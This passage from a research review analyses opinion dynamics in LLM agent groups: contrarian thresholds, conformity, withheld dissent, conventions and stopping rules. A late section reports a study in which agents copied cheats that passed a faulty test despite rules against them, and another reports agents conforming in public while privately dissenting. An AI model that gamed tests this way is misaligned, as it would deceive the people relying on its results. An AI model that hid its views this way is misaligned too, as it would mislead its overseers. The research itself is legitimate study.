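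Contrarians may also keep their own preference for A while opposing the majority, instead of reversing their answers. The first threshold in the h = 0.1 column then falls from 13% to about 11%, because these agents are even more likely to pick A when B leads.

The same thing happens in majority rule. *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule* combines contrarians with groups of four that favour one option when tied. If 60% of ties go to A, A needs only 43% initial support to win without contrarians. According to Galam's equation, a majority for B then survives only up to about 11% contrarians, compared with 17% without that bias. For most combinations of tie-breaking bias and contrarian share, the final split doesn't depend on the initial one. Contrarians usually make a result less one-sided, but here they can help the favoured option by making its rival's majority unstable.

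This suggests a use for temporary contrarians. In a group of 50 with β = 2 and h = 0.1 that is stuck on B, seven contrarians would be enough to raise support for A to about 83%. If they then went back to responding normally, support would rise to 99%. This is only a prediction, and adding contrarians would help only if the agents' shared preference for A is right. If B is the better answer, contrarians could make the group abandon it.

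Reluctance to switch lowers the contrarian threshold in another way. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2016), in *Explosive Phase Transition in a Majority-Vote Model with Inertia*, let an agent count its own opinion with weight w and the average of its neighbours' opinions with weight 1 − w. It then tends to switch only if the share of neighbours that disagree exceeds

1/[2(1 − w)]

This is 50% for w = 0 and 75% for w = 1/3, which is close to Gemini's average.

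Suppose every agent in a large group sees all the others and acts as a contrarian in a fraction *a* of its updates. The majority then makes up a fraction 1 − *a* of the group. An agent that has left the majority returns only if that fraction is above its switching threshold. So if agents switch only when more than 75% of the others disagree with them, a majority survives as long as no more than 25% of updates are contrarian, compared with 50% for agents that aren't reluctant to switch.

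If the two answers have different switching thresholds, they also have different contrarian thresholds. The next table lists the contrarian thresholds calculated from Gemini's results by treating each switching threshold as a sharp limit. Gemini's responses change more gradually, so the true contrarian thresholds are probably lower.

| Question about | Most contrarians a "yes" majority can withstand | Most contrarians a "no" majority can withstand |
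|---|---|---|
| Values | 37% | 15% |
| Opinions | 38% | 20% |
| Beliefs | 32% | 31% |
| Intentions | 16% | 24% |
| Attitudes | 8% | 37% |

In a group of 100 agents answering a question about attitudes, ten contrarians could therefore remove a majority for "yes" but not a majority for "no". A single threshold for the number of contrarians would be wrong for at least one of the answers.

Reluctance also makes a lost majority harder to recover. In Chen and colleagues' simulations of random networks with an average of 20 neighbours per agent, the majority disappeared abruptly when w was above about 0.23, the value at which an agent switches once 65% of its neighbours disagree with it. With w = 0.3, both a majority and an even split could persist when agents made the opposite choice in about 14% of their updates. With w = 0.35, an evenly split group did not form a majority even as that rate fell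 to zero. Removing the contrarians would not bring back the majority among agents this reluctant. The operator would have to restart the group with most agents already on one side, or stop telling them their previous answers.

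## LLM agents that dissent, resist or stay silent

No known experiment has varied the share of LLM agents told to oppose the majority and recorded the share at which the majority disappears, so the contrarian threshold is untested on LLMs. The nearest evidence comes from agents that move away from a peer's opinion, agents that never change their position, and agents that disagree in private but go along in public. This evidence gives some idea of whether a contrarian instruction would work and how the rest of the group would respond.

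### Adding dissenters

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) varied how many dissenters a single agent saw. The agent read the answers of seven peers, most of whom gave the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the agent adopted that wrong answer, with LLM sizes in billions of parameters.

| Dissenters among the seven peers | Small LLMs (up to 4) | Medium LLMs (7–14) | Large LLMs (27 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
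| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

One or two dissenters made little difference to small and medium LLMs, which abandoned the wrong answer only as the dissenters approached a majority. Large LLMs responded to the first dissenter. But even small LLMs usually resisted seven peers who all gave the wrong answer, presumably because they often knew the right one. That knowledge acts like a strong bias, so these results are weak evidence about choices between neutral options.

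*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) raised the share of agents committed to one position from 5% to 40%. The average opinion of the other agents shifted smoothly, with no tipping point, whereas De Marzo and colleagues found abrupt tipping when they added stubborn agents. The results probably differ because the Bayesian system places opinions on a continuous scale and uses a formula with an adjustable stubbornness setting to determine how far each agent moves. A smooth shift under that formula is not evidence that LLMs choosing for themselves between two options would also shift smoothly.

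### Agents that move away from a peer

Dhayalkar measured how eight open LLMs, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, respond to one peer. The test used 45 claims, of which 15 were true, 15 popular falsehoods and 15 uncertain. In each exchange, the agent's chat history included its stated confidence in a claim. Dhayalkar then gave the agent a peer's confidence and asked it to update its own.

Dhayalkar ran 8,820 exchanges per LLM, covering every combination of seven starting values, seven peer values, four wordings and 45 claims. In another 315 per LLM, he asked the agent to reconsider without mentioning a peer, for a total of 73,080 exchanges across eight LLMs. He computed each answer from the probabilities the LLM gave to every two-digit number, so random sampling did not affect the results.

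The realised weight expresses how far the agent moved towards the peer:

λ = (new confidence − old confidence) / (peer's confidence − old confidence)

If an agent at 20% hears a peer at 80% and moves to 50%, the weight on the peer's figure is 0.5. The weight is 1 if the agent moves to 80%, 0 if it stays at 20%, and −0.1 if it drops to 14%. Models in which agents average the opinions they hear cannot produce a negative weight, because an average always lies within the range of the numbers averaged.

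The table shows how often the weight was negative when the two opinions were at least 30 points apart. It also shows the drift, the average change in a pair's mean confidence after each has heard the other.

| LLM | Moves away from the peer | Drift on true claims (points) | Drift on false claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 21.9% | +22.9 | +24.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.6% | +10.0 | +9.6 |
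| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.1% | +0.3 | −7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.5% | +6.9 | −2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.2% | +10.2 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.2% | +10.7 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | +18.7 | −8.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | +5.0 | −8.4 |

Dhayalkar describes the negative weights as active repulsion, but some may instead reflect the agent's own drift, the change it would make without hearing anyone. Suppose an agent at 80% would drift to 90% on its own, but moves only to 85% after hearing a peer at 20%. The peer has pulled it down, yet the weight is negative. The published negative weights are not corrected for drift, though Dhayalkar did correct for it when counting answers outside the range between the two opinions. Such answers made up 22% to 68% of updates, depending on the LLM, but only 4% to 38% when Dhayalkar counted just those that went against the LLM's drift.

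Negative weights also don't make these agents contrarians, because each agent heard only one peer, not a majority. The behaviour may be limited to small models, since Yang's test of five frontier LLMs, described earlier, found none that moved away from a strongly disagreeing neighbour.

### From single exchanges to populations

Dhayalkar then ran 640 groups of 12 real LLM agents for eight rounds, with each agent hearing one neighbour per round. The gap between the most extreme opinions widened in 6% to 26% of rounds, depending on the LLM, but never widened when agents simply averaged opinions. On false claims, Gemma 3 4B groups ended with an average confidence of 79%, Qwen2.5 7B groups with 73% and Llama groups with 14%. Changing the LLM moved average confidence by up to 82 percentage points, compared with at most 11 for changing the network.

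The results for 10,000 agents come from simulations in which no LLM took part. Dhayalkar turned each LLM's measured responses into a rule, interpolating between measured values, and applied it for 30 rounds in 1,620 runs per LLM. In one-step tests against the 12-agent groups, simple averaging had errors 1.3 to 4 times as large as those of the fitted rules.

In the simulations, populations based on four of the eight LLMs came to believe false claims: the two smallest Qwen models, Qwen2.5 7B, and Gemma 3 4B. The two smallest Qwen models drift toward belief about equally on true and false claims, so their agreement doesn't indicate whether a claim is true. The other two drift slightly toward disbelief on false claims on average, yet 83% and 88% of their runs ended in belief. Drift varies by claim and starting point, which the average doesn't show. The simulations also used only two of the 15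 falsehoods, that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that people use 10% of their brains.

Changing only the peers' wording also changed the result. Simulated Qwen2.5 3B agents ended at an average of 30% when peers sounded certain and 61% when peers sounded unsure.

Dhayalkar's title, *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, is too broad. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average, but each agent heard one neighbour at a time and never faced a local majority, so the experiment left out the main way networks protect minorities. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's groups, where agents learned what share of all their neighbours disagreed, a 20% minority that held "no" survived on some networks but not on others, although a "yes" minority disappeared on all ten.

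Some simulated runs also included stubborn agents, which always held a confidence of 95%. The table shows how often the populations reached consensus.

| Simulated LLM | No stubborn agents | 10% stubborn agents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.4% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.7% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.4% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 83.3% |

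The stubborn agents moved the final average by at most 15 points. Dhayalkar concludes that they break up a population without winning it over.

Part of the fall in consensus follows from its definition, which requires the standard deviation of opinions to be below 0.12. If 10% of agents sit at 0.95 and the other 90% agree exactly on x, the standard deviation is 0.3 × (0.95 − x). This exceeds 0.12 whenever x is below 0.55, so the run counts as a failure despite the agreement among the 90%. The finding that polarisation did not increase is no more informative, because a population counted as polarised only if more than 20% of agents were on each side. The definition probably doesn't explain the whole fall, though, because Llama's consensus rate fell to zero even though its simulated agents stayed confident about true claims, which kept their opinions close to those of the stubborn agents. Measuring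 agreement among the ordinary agents alone would show how much they fragmented.

### Private dissent and public agreement

An agent can also disagree without showing it. Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject a norm but follow it in public because each believes the others accept it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tested whether this happens among LLM agents, using eight LLMs and 100 scenarios, such as a return-to-office rule. In each scenario, 16 of 20 agents received a private belief against the policy and four received one in favour. The agents gave their views in private, then joined a group discussion.

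Between 64% (GPT-4o mini) and 94% (Kimi K2.7) of the opponents conformed in public, counting neutral statements as conformity. A keyword program scored the statements. Its scores matched those of human readers 82% of the time, but it tended to underestimate conformity.

The prompt encouraged conformity by telling opponents that others seemed to support the policy and that they should try to fit in. When YS removed both instructions, conformity still ranged from 52% to 92%, which YS takes as proof that it emerges from the interaction. The test does show that the explicit instructions were not the only cause. But the prompt still described who had endorsed the policy, in wording meant to put social pressure on opponents not to dissent.

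After two rounds, YS inserted a message from a dissenter who voiced serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them. Public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of scenarios for GPT-4o, and in at most 26% for each of the other seven LLMs. Agents that follow majorities would be expected to ignore a lone dissenter, but vote counts don't explain as easily why the dissenter's success depended on the kind of support claimed. For GPT-4o, a dissenter who claimed to have spoken privately with several like-minded people succeeded in 64% of scenarios, while one who reported an anonymous poll with 80% opposed succeeded in only 25%. Llama 3.3 70B showed the same order, at 47% and 36%. Kimi never responded to any version of the message.

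The discussion left the agents underestimating opposition to the policy. 80% of members opposed it, but when asked privately afterwards, GPT-4o mini agents guessed 66% on average, GPT-4o agents 49% and Kimi agents 42%.

Private answers are also prompted, so they may not reveal what an LLM would otherwise conclude. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined the internal activity of agents that had given in to a unanimous majority. In all four LLMs they tested, agents that stated the majority's answer still represented the premise behind their own original answer. They did so even when the researchers hid that earlier answer from them, which means the LLMs could work out the premise again from the question. However, the agents also represented the premise behind the majority's answer, and strengthening the original premise restored their first answer only in the two Qwen models. The agents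 therefore retain a trace of disagreement, but it may not be a belief they are withholding.

Models in this field treat silent dissenters as conformists because a response curve records only what agents state. The difference between silent dissenters and true conformists matters if the dissenters' private answers influence what they state later.

### When silence costs the group the right answer

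Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, built that influence into a model. Each agent has a private answer and a public one, and one of the two options is correct. An agent whose private answer differs from the majority it sees has a probability c of withholding it and stating the majority's answer instead. If it does, it then adopts the majority's answer privately with probability b. (Mansuri and colleagues write b as a, which already stands for the share of contrarians.) An agent that states its private answer reconsiders it with a probability that grows with the disagreement it sees, up to a maximum of ρ. When it reconsiders, it arrives at the correct answer with probability r.

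Suppose nearly everyone is wrong. A correct agent then always faces a wrong majority. If it stays silent, it loses its answer with probability b, an expected loss of cb. If it speaks, it may reconsider and go wrong, with probability ρ(1 − r), but its statement also prompts others to reconsider and gains ρr correct agents on average. The net gain from speaking is ρ(2r − 1), which is the net correction rate, γ. The correct minority grows if (1 − c)γ is larger than cb, or in other words if c is below the critical withholding rate

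c* = γ/(γ + b)

With ρ = 1, r = 0.8 and b = 0.5, γ is 0.6 and c* is about 55%. If agents always adopt what they state, c* falls to 37.5%. If they never adopt it, the minority can recover at any withholding rate below 100%. Unlike the ordinary majority-vote model, this model therefore allows a small minority to overturn a large majority, but only if agents who reconsider are right more often than not.

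Mansuri and colleagues estimated the rates by giving nine LLMs a hiring decision. Five agents shared a briefing that favoured the weaker of two candidates, and each held private findings that together pointed to the stronger one. Over three rounds, each agent made a public recommendation and could reveal one finding per round. Each agent also gave a private answer in response to a separate prompt.

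Some groups were told to answer honestly even if everyone else disagreed, some received no instruction, and some were told that the team valued agreement and would evaluate them on cohesion. Withholding rose with the pressure to agree. The further a group's withholding rate exceeded its critical rate, c*, the less accuracy it gained from discussion. The same relation appeared on two other benchmarks, HiddenBench and the medical MedEInst. It was unclear on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, where c* was zero because agents that changed their answers tended to get worse.

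In all six LLMs that the researchers tested with and without reasoning, discussion improved accuracy less when the agents reasoned before answering. Reasoning had no consistent effect on withholding, but it tended to make the agents' private answers follow the majority more often, which lowers c*. Agents using reasoning models also mostly revealed findings that supported their own answer. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, revealed more of the decisive findings and gained more from discussion.

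Mansuri and colleagues also set the withholding rate directly by replacing agents' public answers. When every agent had to state the majority's answer, the gain from discussion almost vanished in all four LLMs tested. When every agent's private answer became public, only GPT-4o mini improved, because the other three LLMs' public and private answers already matched.

That last result suggests that much of the measured "withholding" is agreement. The measure counts every round in which an agent moves to the majority's answer, even when new evidence has persuaded it. In most of the rounds counted for the reasoning models, the visible evidence supported the majority's answer and the agent privately gave that answer too, so these agents were mostly agreeing. The forced test is therefore better evidence than the estimated rates that silence does harm. The model also underestimates how often groups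 recover from a wrong majority, because it can't represent the discovery of a decisive fact.

### How many contrarians an LLM group could absorb

The formula a_c = ½(1 − 1/β), derived earlier from the S-shaped response curve, predicts the contrarian threshold from a measured majority force β. De Marzo and colleagues reported critical group sizes for three LLMs, which give β at those sizes. Itkin measured β for DeepSeek at about 1.9, independent of group size.

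The third column of the table assumes that contrarians respond to the list exactly as strongly as conformists do, but in the opposite direction. The last column assumes that they oppose every majority, however slim. All these figures are new calculations.

| LLM and group size | β | Most contrarians a majority can withstand, if they mirror conformists | The same, if they always oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
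| Llama 3 70B, 30 agents | 1.7 | 6 (21%) | 3 (12%) |
| DeepSeek, 100 agents | 1.9 | 23 (24%) | 14 (15%) |
| GPT-4o, 80 agents | 2.2 | 21 (27%) | 14 (18%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 1,000 agents | 3.5 | about 355 (36%) | about 268 (27%) |

For Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, whose β was too high to measure, both thresholds should be close to 50%.

The lower figures are probably the better guess. An agent told to support the less popular option first has to work out which option that is, and the older LLMs were much better at identifying a majority when asked to than at following one. So an instructed contrarian may respond more sharply to a slim majority than the conformists around it do.

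These thresholds concern a majority, since a single reliable contrarian already rules out unanimity.

DeepSeek would suit a first test because its constant β allows groups large enough to keep chance fluctuations small. In a group of 200 that starts unanimous, 20 contrarians should leave a majority of 83% to 85% under either assumption, and 80 contrarians should leave no majority. Contrarian shares between 15% and 24% would be harder to interpret, because any surviving majority would be weak enough to reverse by chance.

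### What could make the prediction fail

Agents told to act as contrarians may not always do so. If they follow the instruction in only a fraction f of their updates and otherwise conform, the share of agents that must receive it to remove the group's majority rises from a_c to a_c/f. With DeepSeek's threshold of 24%, agents that oppose half the time would have to make up 47% of the group. If they opposed in fewer than 24% of updates, the group would keep its majority even if every agent had the instruction.

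*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to expect some loss of this kind. In its experiments, 25 agents with assigned roles and initial stances on contested topics wrote for ten rounds. The agents ran on three open LLMs with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Even agents that saw only their own earlier texts lost an average of 44% of the variance in their stances. Groups that interacted ended less diverse than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 runs, and in 53 runs every agent that still took a side took the same one.

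Fadel and colleagues also tried three prompting strategies to preserve disagreement. One included a devil's advocate, a separate writer that argued the opposite case to any agent that had held its position for several rounds. This strategy preserved the most variance, but none of them prevented the collapse, and they mostly delayed it by about one round. The devil's advocate challenged agents individually, whatever the majority thought, so the experiment does not test contrarians.

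Agents might stick to their roles better in the 50-agent design, where they have no memory and the program could repeat the contrarian instruction at every update. The opponents in YS's experiment mostly conformed even though their prompt always included their private belief. But that prompt also included an instruction to fit in, which a contrarian prompt would not.

If the agents preferred one option, that would also disrupt the prediction, because each option would have its own threshold, as the previous section showed. To account for this, an experimenter would need to either use neutral options and swap their labels at each update, or do separate runs starting from a majority for each option.

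The formula's most serious difficulty arises when agents exchange reasons, because it treats opposition as a fixed habit, while LLM agents' willingness to disagree depends on the information they have. In Mansuri and colleagues' experiments, agents withheld dissent least on HiddenBench, where each private clue ruled out one option, and most on MedEInst, where most clues were neutral. In Dhayalkar's experiments, the same number from a peer had a different effect depending on how confident the peer sounded. Galam allows opposition to vary with the size of the majority, but no version of the contrarian model lets it vary with the quality of the argument. An instructed contrarian might oppose reliably on a matter of taste but give way once the majority produces a proof. Researchers would then have to measure its response curve on the question at hand, with the arguments included, before they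 could use the formula to predict the group's behavior.

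## From yes-or-no votes to working teams of agents

Unlike agents that only pick A or B from a list of votes, agents on a working team read arguments, remember earlier exchanges, hear from only some teammates, and copy each other's work. Most of these differences make agreement more likely, though often on an answer that the starting opinions would not predict. Regular oscillation remains rare, and lasting splits appear mainly when camps rarely hear from each other or when agents have instructions to keep their views.

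### Written arguments

Yazici and colleagues had 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents discuss subjects such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. Each agent read its own and its neighbours' last messages, and a separate LLM scored every message from 0 (against) to 1 (for). In the Bitcoin discussions, the standard deviation of the scores fell exponentially from about 0.4 to about 0.1.

The DeGroot model, which roughly predicted how fast these groups agreed, implies that disagreement halves every

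ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

rounds, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute size, of the matrix of weights that agents give one another. Suppose each of 20 agents gives its own last opinion a weight of 80% and divides the rest equally among the agents it hears. By this formula, disagreement halves in about three rounds if everyone hears everyone, but takes about 70 if the agents sit in a ring and hear only the two next to them. After ten rounds, the ring would seem to have a lasting split when it was only slow to agree.

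The model's forecasts of whether agents would end up for, neutral or against were right 32% of the time, about as often as random guesses. Groups that started mostly against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that started mostly in favour could end up against it. With veganism it was the other way round. Written argument therefore seems to promote lock-in, but mainly on the side the LLM is biased towards for that subject.

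Part of the agreement came from the prompt, which set the percentage weight each agent should give its own view. When Yazici and colleagues left the percentages out, the final spread doubled from 0.083 to 0.165. Giving agents these weights is also close to telling them to follow the DeGroot model, so the match in speed is less surprising.

Arguments may also move agents toward agreement, because LLMs accept arguments more readily than they reject them. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites this finding from debates that Cau and colleagues simulated in 2025, and adds that fallacious arguments had a measurable effect.

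### Many options and no view of the group

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) removed the list of votes. In its naming game, a program repeatedly picked two of 24 agents at random, and the two each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five meetings, but the prompt did not mention that they belonged to a larger group.

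With every LLM tested, all the agents in a group came to use the same letter, even though none had an overview of the group. All but the oldest model, Llama 2 70B, reached this point within about 15 rounds, where a round is as many meetings as there are agents. Groups of 200 agreed at a similar speed, and groups that could choose from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

At first, a Llama 3.1 70B agent choosing between the letters Q and M kept its letter 99% of the time after a match and switched 97% of the time after a mismatch. Two agents that met only each other could therefore get stuck swapping letters, like the conformists who revise at the same time, but memory helps them escape. According to the published probabilities, two agents that had just failed to match would fail again about 95% of the time at their second meeting. At the third, when each remembers both failures, they would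 match about 53% of the time, usually on M.

That lean towards M appears only after the agents interact. Without any memories, they chose Q and M about equally often. But an agent that had said M and heard Q, then said Q and heard M, chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. The bias h in the response curve represents a fixed preference, whereas this one depends on the agent's earlier interactions, so asking an agent for its preference beforehand would not reveal it.

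*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds to the objection that LLMs may know such experiments from their training data. Knowing the game could explain why agents coordinate, but not, by itself, why a preference for M first appears at the third meeting.

Flint et al. extended the game to eleven pairs of words and four LLMs. They recorded how likely each LLM was to choose either word for every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run directly. Groups sometimes overturned their members' initial preference. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the LLM and the words. Group preferences also emerged, and grew stronger with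 group size, in a version where agents gave short reasons for their choices.

A few groups never agreed. Large Llama groups often failed to settle on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more". For "less" and "more", the preprint by Flint et al. shows that unanimity on either word is unstable, so a little disagreement grows. The simulated groups then stay in a mixed state that keeps changing. Flint et al. leave the analysis of this state to later work, so it is unclear whether the changes form a regular cycle.

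### Overturning a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly an established convention holds. They started groups in complete agreement on one of two letters and added stubborn agents that always used the other. The whole group adopted the new letter if the share of stubborn agents was above a certain threshold, and otherwise settled into a mix of both letters.

The share of stubborn agents needed to overturn a group's letter ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B, about one agent in a group of 48, to 67% for Llama 2 70B. The letter that groups favoured took more stubborn agents to overturn, and Llama 3.1 70B groups abandoned the other letter without any. Lock-in can therefore be very strong or nearly absent in the same game, depending on the LLM and which option the group holds.

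For most of the LLMs, Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned only if the group switched within 30 rounds. Groups near a tipping point may take longer to switch, so a smaller minority might succeed in a system that runs for weeks.

### Who hears whom

Sparse connections slow agreement, but they don't always preserve disagreement. Yang compared agents on a ring with agents that all heard one another, measuring opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. The Claude agents ended with a spread of 6.9 on the ring and 0.2 when all were connected. For DeepSeek, the spreads were 4.9 and 3.6. Each figure comes from only three runs.

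Yang also set up two communities with opposite opinions. When the agents had no special instructions, the gap between the communities shrank to roughly half its initial size or less for all five LLMs, but it hardly changed when a prompt gave the agents a confirmation bias.

In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) varied homophily, the tendency of agents to be linked to others with the same starting opinion. Their 100 agents debated in pairs whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts are replaced. An agent that accepted its opponent's argument moved one step toward its opponent's opinion on a seven-point scale, and one that rejected it moved one step away.

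Llama 3.2 3B agents drifted towards agreeing that the ship was the same, fastest when many links joined opposite camps. With complete homophily, the camps broke up much more slowly. Gemma 3 4B agents barely changed their opinions on any network. Groups that started with a 50–50 or 90–10 split still had that split after 100 rounds.

The Gemma groups did change when the prompt included the opinions of an agent's neighbours. The view that the ship was the same could even spread from 10 agents to most of the group, but only on the network where links joined opposite camps. Majority rule may well explain how this minority view spread. On that network, nearly all the neighbours of an agent in the 90% camp belonged to the other 10%, so the minority view was the majority view among that agent's neighbours.

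Llama groups moved towards the minority's view on most of the other networks too, so they were probably also biased towards it. The experiment cannot separate the two causes, because the minority always held the positive view. Cau and colleagues used only one network for each level of homophily, so some of the differences between levels may be due to the particular networks used.

### Indifference, polarisation and consensus

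An even split can mean that half the agents firmly support each side, or that no one has a firm opinion. El and colleagues distinguish the two by asking each agent for its vote five times per round, scoring each answer as +1 or −1, and averaging the scores. A 3–2 vote gives an opinion with a magnitude of 0.2, and a 5–0 vote gives a magnitude of 1. The group's conviction is the average of the squared opinions, so it is near zero in an indifferent group and near one in a polarised or unanimous group.

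Most of El and colleagues' groups started out indifferent, then moved towards consensus or polarisation as agents exchanged messages. The overall frequency of each outcome is less informative, because the researchers set the boundaries between the three categories so that each would contain about a third of the observations.

Telling agents that some of their contacts were unfriendly rarely made them contrarians. According to the fitted model, agents still moved towards the opinions of unfriendly contacts in six of the eight combinations of LLM and question type. Only GPT-4o mini, on political statements, clearly moved away from them. This makes a lasting split less likely, and suggests that a designer who wants opposition has to ask for it explicitly.

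The most common type of agent, after those that never changed sides, was the "oscillator", which changed sides more than twice in eight rounds. This isn't necessarily evidence of cycles, because chance could also produce it. An agent that picked a side at random each round would change sides in half the rounds on average, and would count as an oscillator 86% of the time. The agents also all revised at the same time, which can itself cause oscillation.

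The model predicted GPT-4o mini agents' next opinions with 85% to 98% accuracy on networks it had not been fitted to, on a measure where random guessing would score 50%. It scored lower, between 60% and 89%, when predicting all eight rounds from the starting opinions. The lowest score was for mathematical problems on triangular lattices, where the model did only slightly better than a version that ignored the network, which scored 57%.

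Chance also limits how well any model could predict consensus. When El and colleagues reran groups with the same agents, question and network, the groups often ended in different categories. A designer should therefore be able to forecast how often a team will agree more reliably than whether it will agree in a particular run.

### Teams built from one model

Agents that run on the same LLM have similar preferences before they interact. Fadel and colleagues separated the effect of these preferences from the effect of interaction by comparing each group with the same agents working alone. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 1 (the strongest stance), agents started at an average of 0.70. Shared preferences made the agents working alone more moderate, lowering their average to 0.60, while interaction made those in groups more extreme, raising their average to 0.78.

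This result fits models in which agents follow a majority better than it fits averaging models, which would predict a compromise. Only two of the 108 groups polarised, ending with at least seven agents firmly on each side. The variance in agents' stances fell by 86% when every agent heard all the others, by 82% when the network had two communities, and by 70% when agents mostly heard nearby agents.

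The loss also happened early. On average, the variance had halved by about the third round, so a program that starts checking for lost diversity in round five would be too late.

Of the three strategies for preserving disagreement, the most effective one removed agents' names, reminded the agents of arguments that had almost disappeared, and asked each agent for its answer twice, with the arguments in a different order the second time. An agent could change its stance only if both answers moved in the same direction. Agents whose stances had stopped changing also heard from the devil's advocate mentioned earlier.

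| After ten rounds | Ordinary groups | Groups using this strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent had the same stance | 21 of 108 | 0 of 108 |
| Stances differed, but none on the opposing side | 32 of 108 | 5 of 108 |

The delay of about one round mentioned earlier refers only to when the variance halves. The strategy nearly always kept at least one agent on each side over a ten-round discussion, but it might only postpone one-sided agreement in longer ones. The LLM that scored the stances also helped to run the strategy, which could have made the results look better than they were.

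In another strategy, agents gave a private answer before each public one. The variance of their public answers took about a round longer to halve than in ordinary groups, while the variance of their private answers halved about as quickly as in ordinary groups. So the agents kept disagreeing in public after their private views had begun to converge, which is the reverse of the silent dissent described earlier. An operator who saw only the public answers would overestimate how independent the agents still were.

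A team that mixes LLMs can still be predictable. El and colleagues tested their model on groups of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Given the agents' starting opinions, the model scored 70% on political statements and 67% on mathematical problems, similar to its scores for groups running on a single LLM.

### Stopping rules

A program that ends a debate as soon as all agents agree makes unanimity an absorbing state by design. Small teams can then reach consensus by chance. If three agents each answer by coin toss, they all agree in a quarter of rounds. In a debate of up to four rounds that stops at the first agreement, the program will record a consensus 68% of the time. Requiring the same unanimous answer in two consecutive rounds cuts this to about 9%. Fifty agents answering this way would practically never all agree.

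Naming-game experiments use a stricter rule. Flint et al. stop a run when at least 98% of the last 3N meetings ended in a match, where N is the number of agents. But this rule becomes more lenient as groups grow. In a group of 24, a single agent that always used a different word from the rest would cause a mismatch in about 8% of meetings, so the run would continue. In a group of 200, it would cause a mismatch in only 1%, and the run would count as a consensus.

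Stopping a debate after a fixed number of rounds has the opposite weakness, because a group that is still converging can be recorded as split. Logging the votes in each round would let researchers check whether the minority was still shrinking when the debate ended.

### When agents copy actions

Working agents also learn from what others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads among agents that solve programming problems. Each problem had a faulty test that rejected correct code, and the instructions forbade the trick needed to pass it.

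Vaid built 12 networks of 256 GPT-5.6 Luna agents. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time, and 64 others always submitted honest code. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

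Majority rule would have stopped the cheating at once, because five honest neighbours would outvote one cheater. In small teams, too, the first example mattered most. The table shows how often agents cheated when a shared record listed cases of cheating that had been accepted.

| LLM | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
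| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One likely reason is that honest code always failed the faulty test, so a single example of a cheat that passed was worth copying, however few agents had used it. When a behaviour is useful in this way, the number of examples an agent has seen may predict its choice better than the collective opinion does. The choice also depends on the LLM. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

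Cheating spread even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the agents that saw these cheats in the record, 34% went on to cheat.

Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they saw a cheat without a warning, 12 did so after one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and 2 did so after two warnings. But when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In the large networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them. A few dissenters who give a reason can therefore influence a group far more than their votes alone would.

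Whether cheating persists depends on what agents remember. In the large networks, cheating was still spreading when work on the first problem ended, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figure was 39%. Starting a new conversation for each task should therefore remove most of the effect.

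### Agents on a social network

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers evidence from outside the laboratory. Its agents have different owners, instructions and goals. *MoltNet* (2026) analysed 148,000 of them over a month and found that they adopted the norms of their own community and objected when others broke them.

Agents agreed less across the platform as a whole. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), researchers posted questions about influential users and posts. The agents did not converge on the same names, and they relied on made-up references. The most connected accounts also changed quickly, so no lasting leaders emerged. We would expect local agreement and wider disagreement if communities rarely hear from each other, but differences in the owners' instructions could also produce this pattern.

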